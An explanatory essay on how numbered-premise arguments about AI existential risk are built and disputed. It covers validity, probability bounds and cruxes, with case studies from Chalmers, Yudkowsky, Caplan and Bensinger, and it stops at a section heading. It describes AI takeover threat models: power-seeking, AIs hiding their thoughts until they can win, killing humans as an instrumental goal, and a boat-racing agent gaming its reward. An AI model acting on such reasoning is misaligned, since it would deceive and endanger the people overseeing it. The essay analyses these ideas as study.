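# Premise-by-premise arguments about AI risk and how they are used to locate disagreement

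## What is a premise-by-premise argument?

A premise-by-premise argument sets out its supporting claims, called premises, separately and usually with numbers, and states the conclusion they lead to. People on both sides of the debate over whether advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity write this way, largely so that critics can point to the claim they reject. The rules for these arguments come from elementary logic and probability theory, and some disputes about AI risk are about how people apply those rules.

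### A three-premise example

Here is a small argument, invented for illustration but close in shape to ones that philosophers have published:

1. People will build AGI.
2. If people build AGI, some misaligned AGI systems will seek power over humanity.
3. If misaligned AGI systems seek power over humanity, they will take it permanently.

Conclusion: Misaligned AGI systems will permanently take power over humanity.

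Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people or better. Authors define it differently, but the worry about AI risk may not depend on the term. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that the worry depends on whether systems are very good at tasks useful for gaining power.

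A misaligned system pursues goals its designers did not intend. Bales and colleagues mention a system that researchers trained to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for in-game points. The system steered in circles to collect points instead of racing.

Premise 2 usually rests on two theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, defended by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, which holds that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, high intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will care about people. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it does not establish how likely the bad ones are.

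The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing, so a system with a harmless-sounding goal might have a reason to gather power.

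### Validity, soundness and missing premises

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The example is valid because premises 1 and 2 together imply that misaligned systems will seek power, and this, together with premise 3, implies the conclusion.

A valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that toasters are therefore time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises, and the dispute over the AI example is about whether it is sound. A reader can grant that it is valid without conceding anything about AI. But a reader who grants this and denies the conclusion must also deny at least one premise to be consistent.

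Most reasoning about the future is not naturally deductive, because evidence about technology makes a forecast more or less likely but never guarantees it. A writer who recasts such reasoning as a deductively valid argument moves the doubt from the inference to the premises, where a critic can find it. Bales and colleagues advise reading arguments about AI risk as aiming for plausibility rather than proof.

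Some of the doubt may still concern an implicit premise, a claim that an argument needs but does not state. Suppose the example had ended with "so AI will cause an existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The argument would then be invalid, because no premise connects losing power with catastrophe. That connection is a separate premise in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays it out. It should be stated separately because it can be disputed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, does not count it as an existential loss if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives.

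Another implicit premise is that AI systems will have goals. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence both presuppose this, and Bales and colleagues think it may deserve more scrutiny. Carlsmith has argued that people will build goal-directed systems because they are so useful, or that training will produce them without anyone intending it. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

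The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes an argument as credible as possible. When a premise is unstated, this often means supplying the weakest claim that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. A critic who supplies a stronger claim may refute a view that nobody holds.

Sometimes the premise worth arguing about is left unstated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's case against worrying about AI and labels each premise explicit or implicit. Andreessen states that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but only implies that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. A reader worried about AI would probably accept the first premise and reject the second.

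### What rejecting a premise does

Rejecting a premise removes the argument's support for its conclusion, but it does not make the conclusion false. Suppose premise 2 of the example is wrong, and no misaligned system ever seeks power over people. People might still give misaligned systems that power. Bales and colleagues suggest, for instance, that militaries might give AI systems control of drones because the systems do the job well. Carlsmith also says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that there are many other ways to be worried about AI.

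The same limit applies to arguments against worrying about AI risk. In the reconstruction, Andreessen's conclusion is that existential risk arguments are unfounded speculation. Even if his argument were sound, it would show only that the people worried about existential risk had failed to make their case, and the risk could still be real.

### How doubt adds up

Few people are certain of any premise about future AI. Most have credences, which are degrees of belief that can be expressed as probabilities, and they need to know how their credences in the premises of a valid argument should affect their credence in its conclusion.

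The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic around this question. If a claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, Adams and Levine wrote in a 1975 paper, then the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original result to Patrick Suppes, in 1966. The bound holds because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

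Someone who gives each of five premises a probability of 90% has an uncertainty of 10% about each, and these uncertainties add up to 50%. If they also accept the argument as valid, they must give the conclusion a probability of at least 50%, but they need not go higher. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

That is the worst case, in which no two premises fail together. If the five premises are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of another, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90%. The same five credences are therefore compatible with anything from 50% to 90%, depending on how the premises are related. Each of these figures is a minimum for the conclusion, which might also come true in a way the argument leaves out.

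A weakness of the rule is that it counts the uncertainty of every premise, even those the conclusion does not depend on, so adding unnecessary premises can lower the guaranteed minimum. Adams and Levine proved a refined version that gives no weight to unnecessary premises and reduced weight to premises that can replace one another.

### Judging each premise on the ones before it

For an estimate, as opposed to a guaranteed minimum, the tool is conditional probability: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A. Multiply both sides by the probability of A, do the same again for a third claim, and the result is the chain rule:

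P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build AGI. If they do, she thinks there is a 40% chance that misaligned AGI systems will seek power, and if that happens too, a 50% chance that the systems will take power permanently. Her probability for the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%.

Now suppose she forgets the assumptions and writes down her plain credence in each claim. Misaligned AGI cannot seek power if there is no AGI, so her plain credence in B is only 32%. If C can happen only when A and B are both true, her plain credence in C is 16%. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.32 by 0.16 gives about 4%, a quarter of the right answer, because she has counted her doubt about AGI three times and her doubt about power-seeking twice.

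Readers can make a similar mistake without doing any arithmetic. Premise 3 asks how likely something is given systems that already match people at most intellectual work and are already trying to take over. Anyone who pictures the chatbot on their phone instead will find the premise silly, but they are judging it without its assumption. The assumption can also make premise 3 harder to believe, because a world in which premise 2 came true might already have had some frightening accidents that put governments on alert.

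A premise of the form "if A then B" can be given two different probabilities, depending on how "if" is read. In elementary logic, the conditional is false only when A is true and B is false, so anyone who doubts A must find it fairly likely. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, and B has a probability of 20% given A. The conditional then has a probability of 60%, because the one case that makes it false has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Adams's rule uses the 60%, and the chain rule uses the 20%. Used properly, the two rules agree. Under Adams's rule, the uncertainties of 50% and 40% leave a minimum of 10% for B, and under the chain rule, 0.5 × 0.2 is also 10%. But if a survey question asks for "your probability for premise 2" and does not specify which one, the answers will be a mixture of the two.

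### Conjunctive and disjunctive outcomes

An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. The takeover in the example looks conjunctive because it has three steps, each of which could fail. But premise 3 is itself disjunctive, since the systems could succeed in several ways. Bales and colleagues list three: AI systems might outthink people, they might outnumber them (software is easy to copy), or people might hand over power voluntarily. If each route independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 66%.

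Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from survival. They take an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do they will destroy humanity, and list four main ways for it to fail:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

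Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The authors compare them to layers of Swiss cheese and note that humanity's prospects depend partly on whether the holes in each layer are independent of the holes in the others. They frame the argument around survival so that a sceptic has to explain how humanity survives, and cannot just call each story of destruction speculative.

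An argument's author chooses how to divide an outcome into steps, and that choice can affect the resulting probability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for one version of this problem, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages and multiplies probabilities that are each too low.

### Cruxes, and three jobs for one format

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion. Not every premise a person rejects is a crux. Suppose Ana gives the three premises of the example 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, so she gives the conclusion about 50%. Ben agrees with her about the first and third but gives the second 5%, so he gives the conclusion about 3%. Premise 2 is his crux, because accepting Ana's estimate for it would bring him to her estimate for the conclusion.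 Cal agrees with Ana about the first premise but gives the second and third 5% each. Accepting her estimate for premise 2 would bring him only to about 4%, so that premise alone is not a crux for him.

A crux can also be missing from the list of premises. If Ben rejects premise 2 because he doubts that AI systems will have goals, he and Ana should discuss that doubt. The list only gives them a place to start looking for it.

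People use premise-by-premise arguments to find where they disagree, to persuade readers, and to estimate probabilities. These aims can conflict. A writer who wants to persuade will choose premises the audience already accepts and may be tempted to leave the contested one unstated, which hides the disagreement. A writer who wants to estimate a probability needs claims precise enough to put a number on, and has to allow for routes to the outcome that the argument omits. That precision is hard to achieve, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his own estimate assigns subjective probabilities to claims he has only imprecisely defined. Splitting a premise in two may help two people see where they disagree, but it also adds a conditional probability that the estimator could get wrong.

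An argument can also help locate disagreement even if it persuades hardly anyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) puts a case for paying less attention to AI takeover into numbered form. The first premise is that AI poses an existential risk only because of human frailty. On this view, people can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties, which they have good reason to do anyway. The last premise is that, given all this, there is little need to devote significant resources to superintelligence and takeover scenarios. The paper marks that premise as open to debate. A reader could accept every earlier step and still want to devote those resources, in case the frailties prove hard to fix.

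## What happened when early AI risk arguments were numbered?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it could take over the world. They called this a "foom". Yudkowsky expected one, while Hanson thought the chance was small, and neither began by numbering his premises.

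*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from the debate. Hanson's "What Core Argument?" comes after 52 others, a few of them by guests. He published it on 10 December, four weeks after the first post. He wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, but there was "just not much there".

Hanson restated Yudkowsky's view as he understood it: someone may soon design an AI that grows within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this didn't sound right. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. They were also measuring different things, since Hanson meant a system's total capacity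 to do things, something like economic output, while Yudkowsky was talking partly about the speed of its thinking. After a month of argument, they had not agreed on a conclusion or on the premises.

They also disagreed about whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky said that human thinking has plenty of visible flaws, so an AI could get well past the human level just by correcting them. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He wanted "a direct and clear argument". He had noticed an implicit premise in Yudkowsky's argument, that flaws which are easy to see are also easy to fix.

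The next day Yudkowsky posted fourteen bullet points stating his positions without defending them. He said this went "tremendously against my grain", but that the two could discuss his reasons only once they had his positions straight. In one, he wrote that his core argument did not need a one-week foom and would work with one lasting two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. Within a few comments, the two had found that his argument needed a premise about secrecy if the foom was slow. The bullet points still weren't an argument, because Yudkowsky did not say which of them supported which.

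When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, the moderator said there had been "a whole debate" just to agree on the motion. They chose to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put a related argument into numbered premises. He says this lets people see what an opponent has to deny, and then assess the drawbacks of denying it. By "singularity" he means an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which in turn design even more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good had described this idea in 1965.

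Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. With his time frames filled in, the argument is:

1. There will be AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, absent defeaters.
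3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades, absent defeaters.

Conclusion: There will be AI++ within centuries, absent defeaters.

He gives two main arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it much faster.

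For premise 2, Chalmers argues that people will create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. He notes that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. He expects machine learning to be extendible because people can improve the algorithm and extend the training.

Premise 3 covers the intelligence explosion, the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If it can design a system that is more intelligent than itself by at least that amount, and each new system can do the same, the gains will eventually add up to AI++. This argument relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

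The thesis greatly affects how much intelligence can grow. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting system. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain stays below 22% no matter how many generations there are.

Chalmers's argument assumes that intelligence is a single measurable thing, and it would fail if the word changed meaning between premises. He also gives a version that replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, such as programming.

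### What "absent defeaters" protects and what it costs

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest in building more intelligent machines, and successful efforts to stop people from building them. The clause limits the premises to what would happen without defeaters, so all three could still be true even if governments banned AI research for a thousand years.

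The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009 and criticized it on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), writing that it amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". By his account, Chalmers had told the audience that a defeater was almost any obstacle, human or natural, to the development of AI.

That objection does not work against the published article, which defines "defeater" more narrowly. Chalmers points out there that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, so if they stop AI+ from leading to AI++, premise 3 is false.

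But the clause about defeaters makes the conclusion conditional, so it is no longer a forecast. Someone who is certain of all three premises but gives a 40% chance to there being no defeaters is committed only to a probability of at least 40% for AI++. Chalmers thinks the defeaters that the argument sets aside are a more serious obstacle than any limit on what AI systems could do, and that the most likely ones involve motivation.

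The clause can also make it harder to say where a disagreement lies. Chalmers admits a blurry line between circumstances that stop people from using a capacity and circumstances that mean they never had it, and gives resource limitations as an example. A critic who expects electricity to run out before anyone builds AI+ might be rejecting premise 2, or accepting it and predicting a defeater.

### Which premises the critics rejected

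The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article. In his 2012 response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says he had wanted anyone who rejected the singularity to be clear about which premises they rejected, and that he was "partially successful". By his count there were seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom three engaged with his arguments in detail. (He was marking his own critics, so the other four might dispute this.)

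Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, disputed premise 1. He suggested that the brain may be too complex for people to emulate before long, and that evolution may be too complex for them to imitate. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries partly because of this complexity.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked premise 3 by pointing out that a series of improvements will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his argument already sets a minimum size for each improvement. That is a fair answer on the logic, but it leaves open whether AI systems will keep finding improvements of that size. Chalmers agrees that a critic can doubt this, and he thinks his argument may depend largely on it. He called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the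 singularity hypothesis*, has since argued that the singularity hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

Some critics objected without rejecting a premise. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that a catastrophe would probably destroy humanity before AI++ arrived. Chalmers could say he was happy with his limited conclusion, which applied only if no defeater, such as a catastrophe, intervened. Hanson objected that this conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that they would not do so within centuries.

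Chalmers thought one of the most interesting responses came from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley, who applied Good's reasoning to teaching. If people could train a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, it could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, so the exercise is to find the step that fails and ask whether it also fails for AI. Chalmers suggested that proportionality may fail, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains.

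Chalmers's own argument goes only as far as the existence of AI++. Whether AI++ would be dangerous is a separate question, and in 2023 he asked for an explicit argument on that too.

### Four claims for Bryan Caplan

The economist Bryan Caplan once challenged people who fear one particular catastrophe to explain why it worries them more than the others. His list of disasters that he considered unlikely included "unfriendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI whose goals are bad for people. In March 2016 Yudkowsky replied with four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied. In shortened form, they are:

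1. **Orthogonality.** Intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal, and means-end reasoning can find ways to achieve any chosen end. AIs are not automatically nice, and moral internalism is false. (Moral internalism is roughly the view that recognising what is right gives a person some motivation to do it.)
2. **Instrumental convergence.** An AI that only wants to make paperclips doesn't hate people, but it could use their atoms. It would also want to improve itself, gain resources and hide its real thoughts until it was nearly certain to win.
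3. **Rapid capability gain.** In scenarios that seem more plausible than not, there is a possibility that AIs will gain capability very rapidly, become far more capable in absolute terms, or both.
4. **The result.** Together, claims 1 to 3 imply that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to be solved.

Caplan (2016) replied within about a day. He agreed with claim 2 and part of claim 1, and disagreed with claims 3 and 4.

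That was much faster than the 2008 debate. Yudkowsky did not have to explain why an AI might harm people it did not hate, since Caplan had accepted this in one word. The two could go straight to how capable AIs would become and how likely AIs were to have dangerous goals. It was faster partly because Caplan could explain much of his answer on claim 3 by saying he thought Hanson had won the 2008 debate.

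### One number, several claims

Claim 1 is a bundled premise, meaning it puts several claims under a single number. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the rest too full of jargon to know whether he agreed, and assumed all the parts were roughly synonymous.

The two claims are different, since someone might think that AIs won't be automatically nice because software has bugs, but still doubt that a highly intelligent system could devote itself to making paperclips. Yudkowsky can therefore learn very little from Caplan's answer about whether Caplan accepts the orthogonality thesis, even though the claim is named after the thesis.

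Bundling several claims into one premise also makes its probability harder to estimate. Doubts about each claim add up just as they would if the claims were separate premises, and a reader who considers only the most obvious claim will miss the doubts about the others.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had a bet with him that AI would not destroy the world, answered the first three claims in turn. The commenter thought that real AIs would not have utility functions, which assign outcomes numerical values that a system tries to maximise. So in the commenter's view, AIs would not pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky imagined, and claims 1 and 2 would be irrelevant. The commenter was in effect rejecting the implicit premise that AI systems will have goals of the relevant kind.

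### A possibility too weak to deny

Caplan said he disagreed with claim 3 "at least in spirit". He saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's scenarios were plausible, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. But he could not reject the claim as written, because such scenarios are always a "possibility" in the literal sense. He wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame.

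A writer who words a premise cautiously so that critics will accept it can end up with a premise that is too weak to be useful. Nearly everyone can accept that rapid capability gain is possible, including people who think it has a one-in-a-million chance, so the writer learns almost nothing from their agreement. The premise doesn't support much of a conclusion either, because a one-in-a-million chance of rapid gain might justify some research but would not make unfriendly AI a critical problem without further premises about the stakes.

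Yudkowsky conceded the point in the comments, writing that "possibility" doesn't mean anything and "only probabilities matter". He did not give the probability Caplan wanted, because he thought nobody had good knowledge of when AGI would arrive. When he tried to infer his expectations from his own behavior, he got a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years. He was more definite about what would happen afterwards, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it continued two years after an AGI could pass a one-hour conversational test of all human capabilities.

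### The premise Caplan supplied

Claim 4 differs from the others because it is mostly about what follows from them. Rejecting it means calling the argument invalid. Caplan rejected it, and he also tried to repair the argument.

He complained that "not automatically nice" is a weak reason to worry, because no creature or species is automatically nice, certainly not humanity. He said that for the conclusion to follow, claim 1 should become something like claim 1′, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Yudkowsky's own wording has the same gap. Claim 1 is only that AIs are not automatically nice, but his explanation in claim 4 includes the much stronger statement that AGI "by default does things we regard as harmful".

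Caplan found 1′ plausible, but only because he expected many governments to create un-nice AIs on purpose. Such AIs scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He even thought that giving AI a greater role in nuclear politics might reduce the danger from human error and passion.

So 1′ isn't enough to worry Caplan. An un-nice AI would also have to be more dangerous than an un-nice government, and that depends largely on how capable the AI became. His answer to claim 4 therefore seems to rest partly on his answer to claim 3.

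Yudkowsky went looking for the remaining disagreement by offering three possible reasons for Caplan's lack of worry:

- **1′a:** A paperclip maximizer would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than people.
- **1′b:** A paperclip maximizer of about human intelligence would not be dangerous, and such systems won't become much smarter than that.
- **1′c:** AGIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximizer are improbable unless governments create them on purpose.

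These are better questions than the original four because each can be answered yes or no and would lead to a different discussion. Caplan did not pick one in the comments that followed, though his post already points to 1′b and 1′c.

A reader called John thought that Caplan had agreed to claim 2 too quickly. That claim seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, so no malevolent government would be necessary. But Caplan could reply that claim 2 is about what a paperclip maximizer would do, not how likely anyone is to build one.

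Another reader gave each of the four claims a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 6%. This required treating claim 4 as another event that might not happen, partly on the grounds that giving AIs the right values could turn out to be easy. But the four claims are not about how hard that will be.

### The half of the argument outside the question

Yudkowsky did discuss how hard it would be, in four further points that he labelled A to D:

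- **A:** Superhuman intelligence will put stresses on safety methods that weaker systems don't, much as a rocket launch puts stresses on materials that a bridge doesn't.
- **B:** People may have to get the design right the first time, as with a space probe that they can't reach to repair.
- **C:** If something goes wrong, a powerful intelligence may search for loopholes in the safety measures, so the work resembles cryptography.
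- **D:** Developers' immediate incentives don't force them to solve these problems, and few seem eager to solve them anyway.

Yudkowsky had asked only which of claims 1 to 4 was false, and Caplan's reply does not mention A to D. But Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on A to D, because engineers may solve even a critical problem in good time, as they do when they keep bridges standing. Yudkowsky's own shorthand for his case was "123ABCD", which leaves out claim 4 but includes A to D.

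Yudkowsky also listed what might have to be true for AGI not to lead to destruction. People might start treating the issue very differently, or he might be wrong that moral internalism is false. The problem might be far easier than it looked, or safety methods for weaker systems might work surprisingly well on superhuman ones. These are close to being his own cruxes, and the last two concern how difficult the problem is. If Caplan had doubts about that difficulty, he could not express them by answering the numbered question.

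In January 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed on a bet, which had the time frame that claim 3 lacked. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). The bet is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's credence, because it is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who needed the money might accept it while thinking that doom was unlikely. A payment in 2030 won't settle which claim was wrong either, since the world could survive that long just because AGI was late.

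## What is Bensinger's "artificially structured" argument?

In 2023 David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky replied, but Chalmers told him more than once that he couldn't see the structure and was "still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument". Chalmers eventually proposed a version himself. In *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Erhardt (2023) thought the two had partly talked past each other.

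Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. He answered Chalmers on 7 May 2023 in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which has five premises and a conclusion. He presented it as his own attempt, not necessarily one his colleagues would endorse.

### What "artificial" concedes

Bensinger began by saying that people who expect AGI ruin do so because they have updated their probabilities on many lines of evidence, not because of a crisp deductive argument. The evidence that matters most varies from person to person, and people may find it hard to identify.

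If an argument needs all five of its premises, refuting one removes all the support it gave its conclusion. Refuting one of five independent pieces of evidence does less damage. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim, and each piece doubles the odds in its favour. The odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If one piece turns out to be worthless, they fall to 16 to 1, which is still about 94%. A critic who refutes one of Bensinger's premises may therefore not have found a crux for him.

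For example, Bensinger's numbered argument includes a claim that AGI systems will behave as if they have goals, but a month earlier, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) had made his case without relying on goals. There he imagined picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing a fast simulation of the human brain. He thought that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at something so hard tend to involve gathering resources and eliminating threats. He added goals to the numbered version mainly because he expected Chalmers's audience to be different from his own. Someone who showed that AI systems won't have goals would therefore still have to answer his point about plans.

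Bensinger still thought that a "pseudo-deductive" argument was useful for organising discussion, because people could say which premises they wanted to examine further. Erhardt, who published a version with at least sixteen numbered steps five days later, defended the format on similar grounds, saying that it is short and forces a writer to see how the ideas fit together. Erhardt added that it isn't always better than an essay, and that some of the arguments in that version weren't deductively valid.

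### The five premises

Bensinger's argument is about "STEM-level AGI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), meaning AGI with "the basic mental machinery" to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He used this term to avoid arguing about whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, already counted as AGI. He dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to the moment a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year. He calls systems built within five years of that moment "early".

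In plain words, the argument is:

1. **Instrumental pressures.** Suppose a STEM-level AGI understands its situation and does not value human survival as an end in itself. As a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), it will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. **Value loading.** As a strong default, without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival as an end in itself.
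3. **High early capabilities.** As a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs until the systems understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. **Conditional ruin.** If there will very likely be no such breakthroughs before people invent STEM-level AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
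5. **Inadequacy.** There will very likely be no such breakthroughs before people invent STEM-level AGI.

Conclusion: Early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

Bensinger breaks the first three premises into smaller claims. Some of them involve a "pivotal act", which here means using an AGI to stop other AGIs from destroying the world.

- **1a.** STEM-level AGIs will by default steer the world toward particular outcomes.
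- **1b.** For most goals that don't include human welfare, killing all humans is worthwhile if there is a cheap and reliable way to do it, because people are potential threats and use resources.
- **1c.** It is very hard to remove this incentive from a system powerful enough for a pivotal act.
- **2a.** If nobody tries to align STEM-level AGIs, they almost certainly won't share human values.
- **2b.** Giving one of the first such systems all of humanity's core values is close to impossible.
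- **2c.** As a strong default, developers won't manage to give it even the goals it would need to be safe.
- **2d.** As a strong default, they won't be able to make it safely want to perform a pivotal act.
- **3a.** Some early developers will be able to build dangerously capable systems.
- **3b.** If some can, many soon will.
- **3c.** If many can, some will do it.

These smaller claims allow more precise disagreement. Bensinger says that 1a and 1b are in effect about the least careful developers in the world, while 1c is the much stronger claim that even the most careful will fail. A critic can accept 1a and 1b and reject only 1c. But not all of the smaller claims add doubt. Anyone who accepts 2c should also accept 2b, since developers who can't instil enough human values for safety can't instil all of them.

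Chalmers asked for the canonical case for each premise, especially 1, 2 and 5. Bensinger collected many links, including Nate Soares's comments on Carlsmith, but knew of no good source that fully covered MIRI's view of 1a. MIRI had never written a canonical argument that STEM-level AGI would be very powerful, and he didn't think it had written a centralised argument for premise 5.

### How premise 4 makes the argument valid

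Let N stand for "there are no breakthroughs before people invent STEM-level AGI" and R for "early STEM-level AGI kills all humans". The argument then has this form:

- Premises 1, 2 and 3 are true.
- If premises 1, 2 and 3 are true and N is very likely, then R is very likely. (Premise 4)
- N is very likely. (Premise 5)
- Therefore, R is very likely.

This argument is valid whatever N and R mean, because premise 4 is that the conclusion is true if the other premises are. Any list of claims becomes a valid argument if you add a premise like that, but readers still have to judge whether the added premise is true.

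Without premise 4, the argument would be invalid, because the other premises don't justify the step from "strong default" to "very likely". A strong default allows exceptions, and several strong defaults together allow more of them. For example, a traveller who has to catch three trains that each usually run on time can't conclude that she will very likely arrive on time.

To test that step, suppose there is a 90% chance of no breakthroughs and, assuming none, each of the three defaults has a 90% chance of holding. If the four are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Most people would not call that "very likely". If each has a probability of 97%, the result is about 89%. To reach 90%, each needs to be about 97.4%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a claim about technology that doesn't exist yet.

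The defaults are probably not independent. Bensinger notes that many of his arguments support more than one premise, so a mistake in one argument could undermine several premises. That overlap would raise the probability that all the premises hold.

The calculation also treats AGI as a single system, whereas 3b and 3c describe many developers. If five developers each had an independent 50% chance of building a system that would kill everyone, the probability that at least one would build such a system would be about 97%. This figure exaggerates the danger, since developers using similar methods may succeed or fail together and a safe system might stop a dangerous one. But it shows that the premises can support a higher probability than simple multiplication gives.

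Premise 5 rules out breakthroughs only before STEM-level AGI is invented, but "early" systems may appear up to five years later. A breakthrough in those years could still prevent the disaster, so Premise 4 also needs the further claim that none will arrive in time. Bensinger thinks humanity will very likely destroy itself within five years of the invention, and plausibly within three months or a year. This would leave little time for a breakthrough, but the estimate is not one of his numbered premises.

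Bensinger anticipated the objection that three strong defaults may not together justify "very likely". He said he could either switch to a probabilistic argument or stipulate that "strong default" means "strong enough to make premise 4 true", depending on the purpose of the conversation. Otherwise, he thought the premise "fairly obvious at a glance".

The stipulation makes premise 4 easier to accept by making premises 1 to 3 harder to accept. It also makes disagreement harder to locate. Suppose a reader gives 90% to each of the three defaults and to premise 5, and treats them as independent, which gives her 66% for the conclusion. Under the stipulation, she must deny that the three defaults are all strong enough, but she has no reason to single one out. Even if she became certain of one, her result would rise only to about 73%. She disagrees with the conclusion because of several small doubts,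 so she has no good answer when asked which premise she rejects.

Switching to probabilities avoids this problem, because she can report all her doubts.

### A premise stronger than the argument needs

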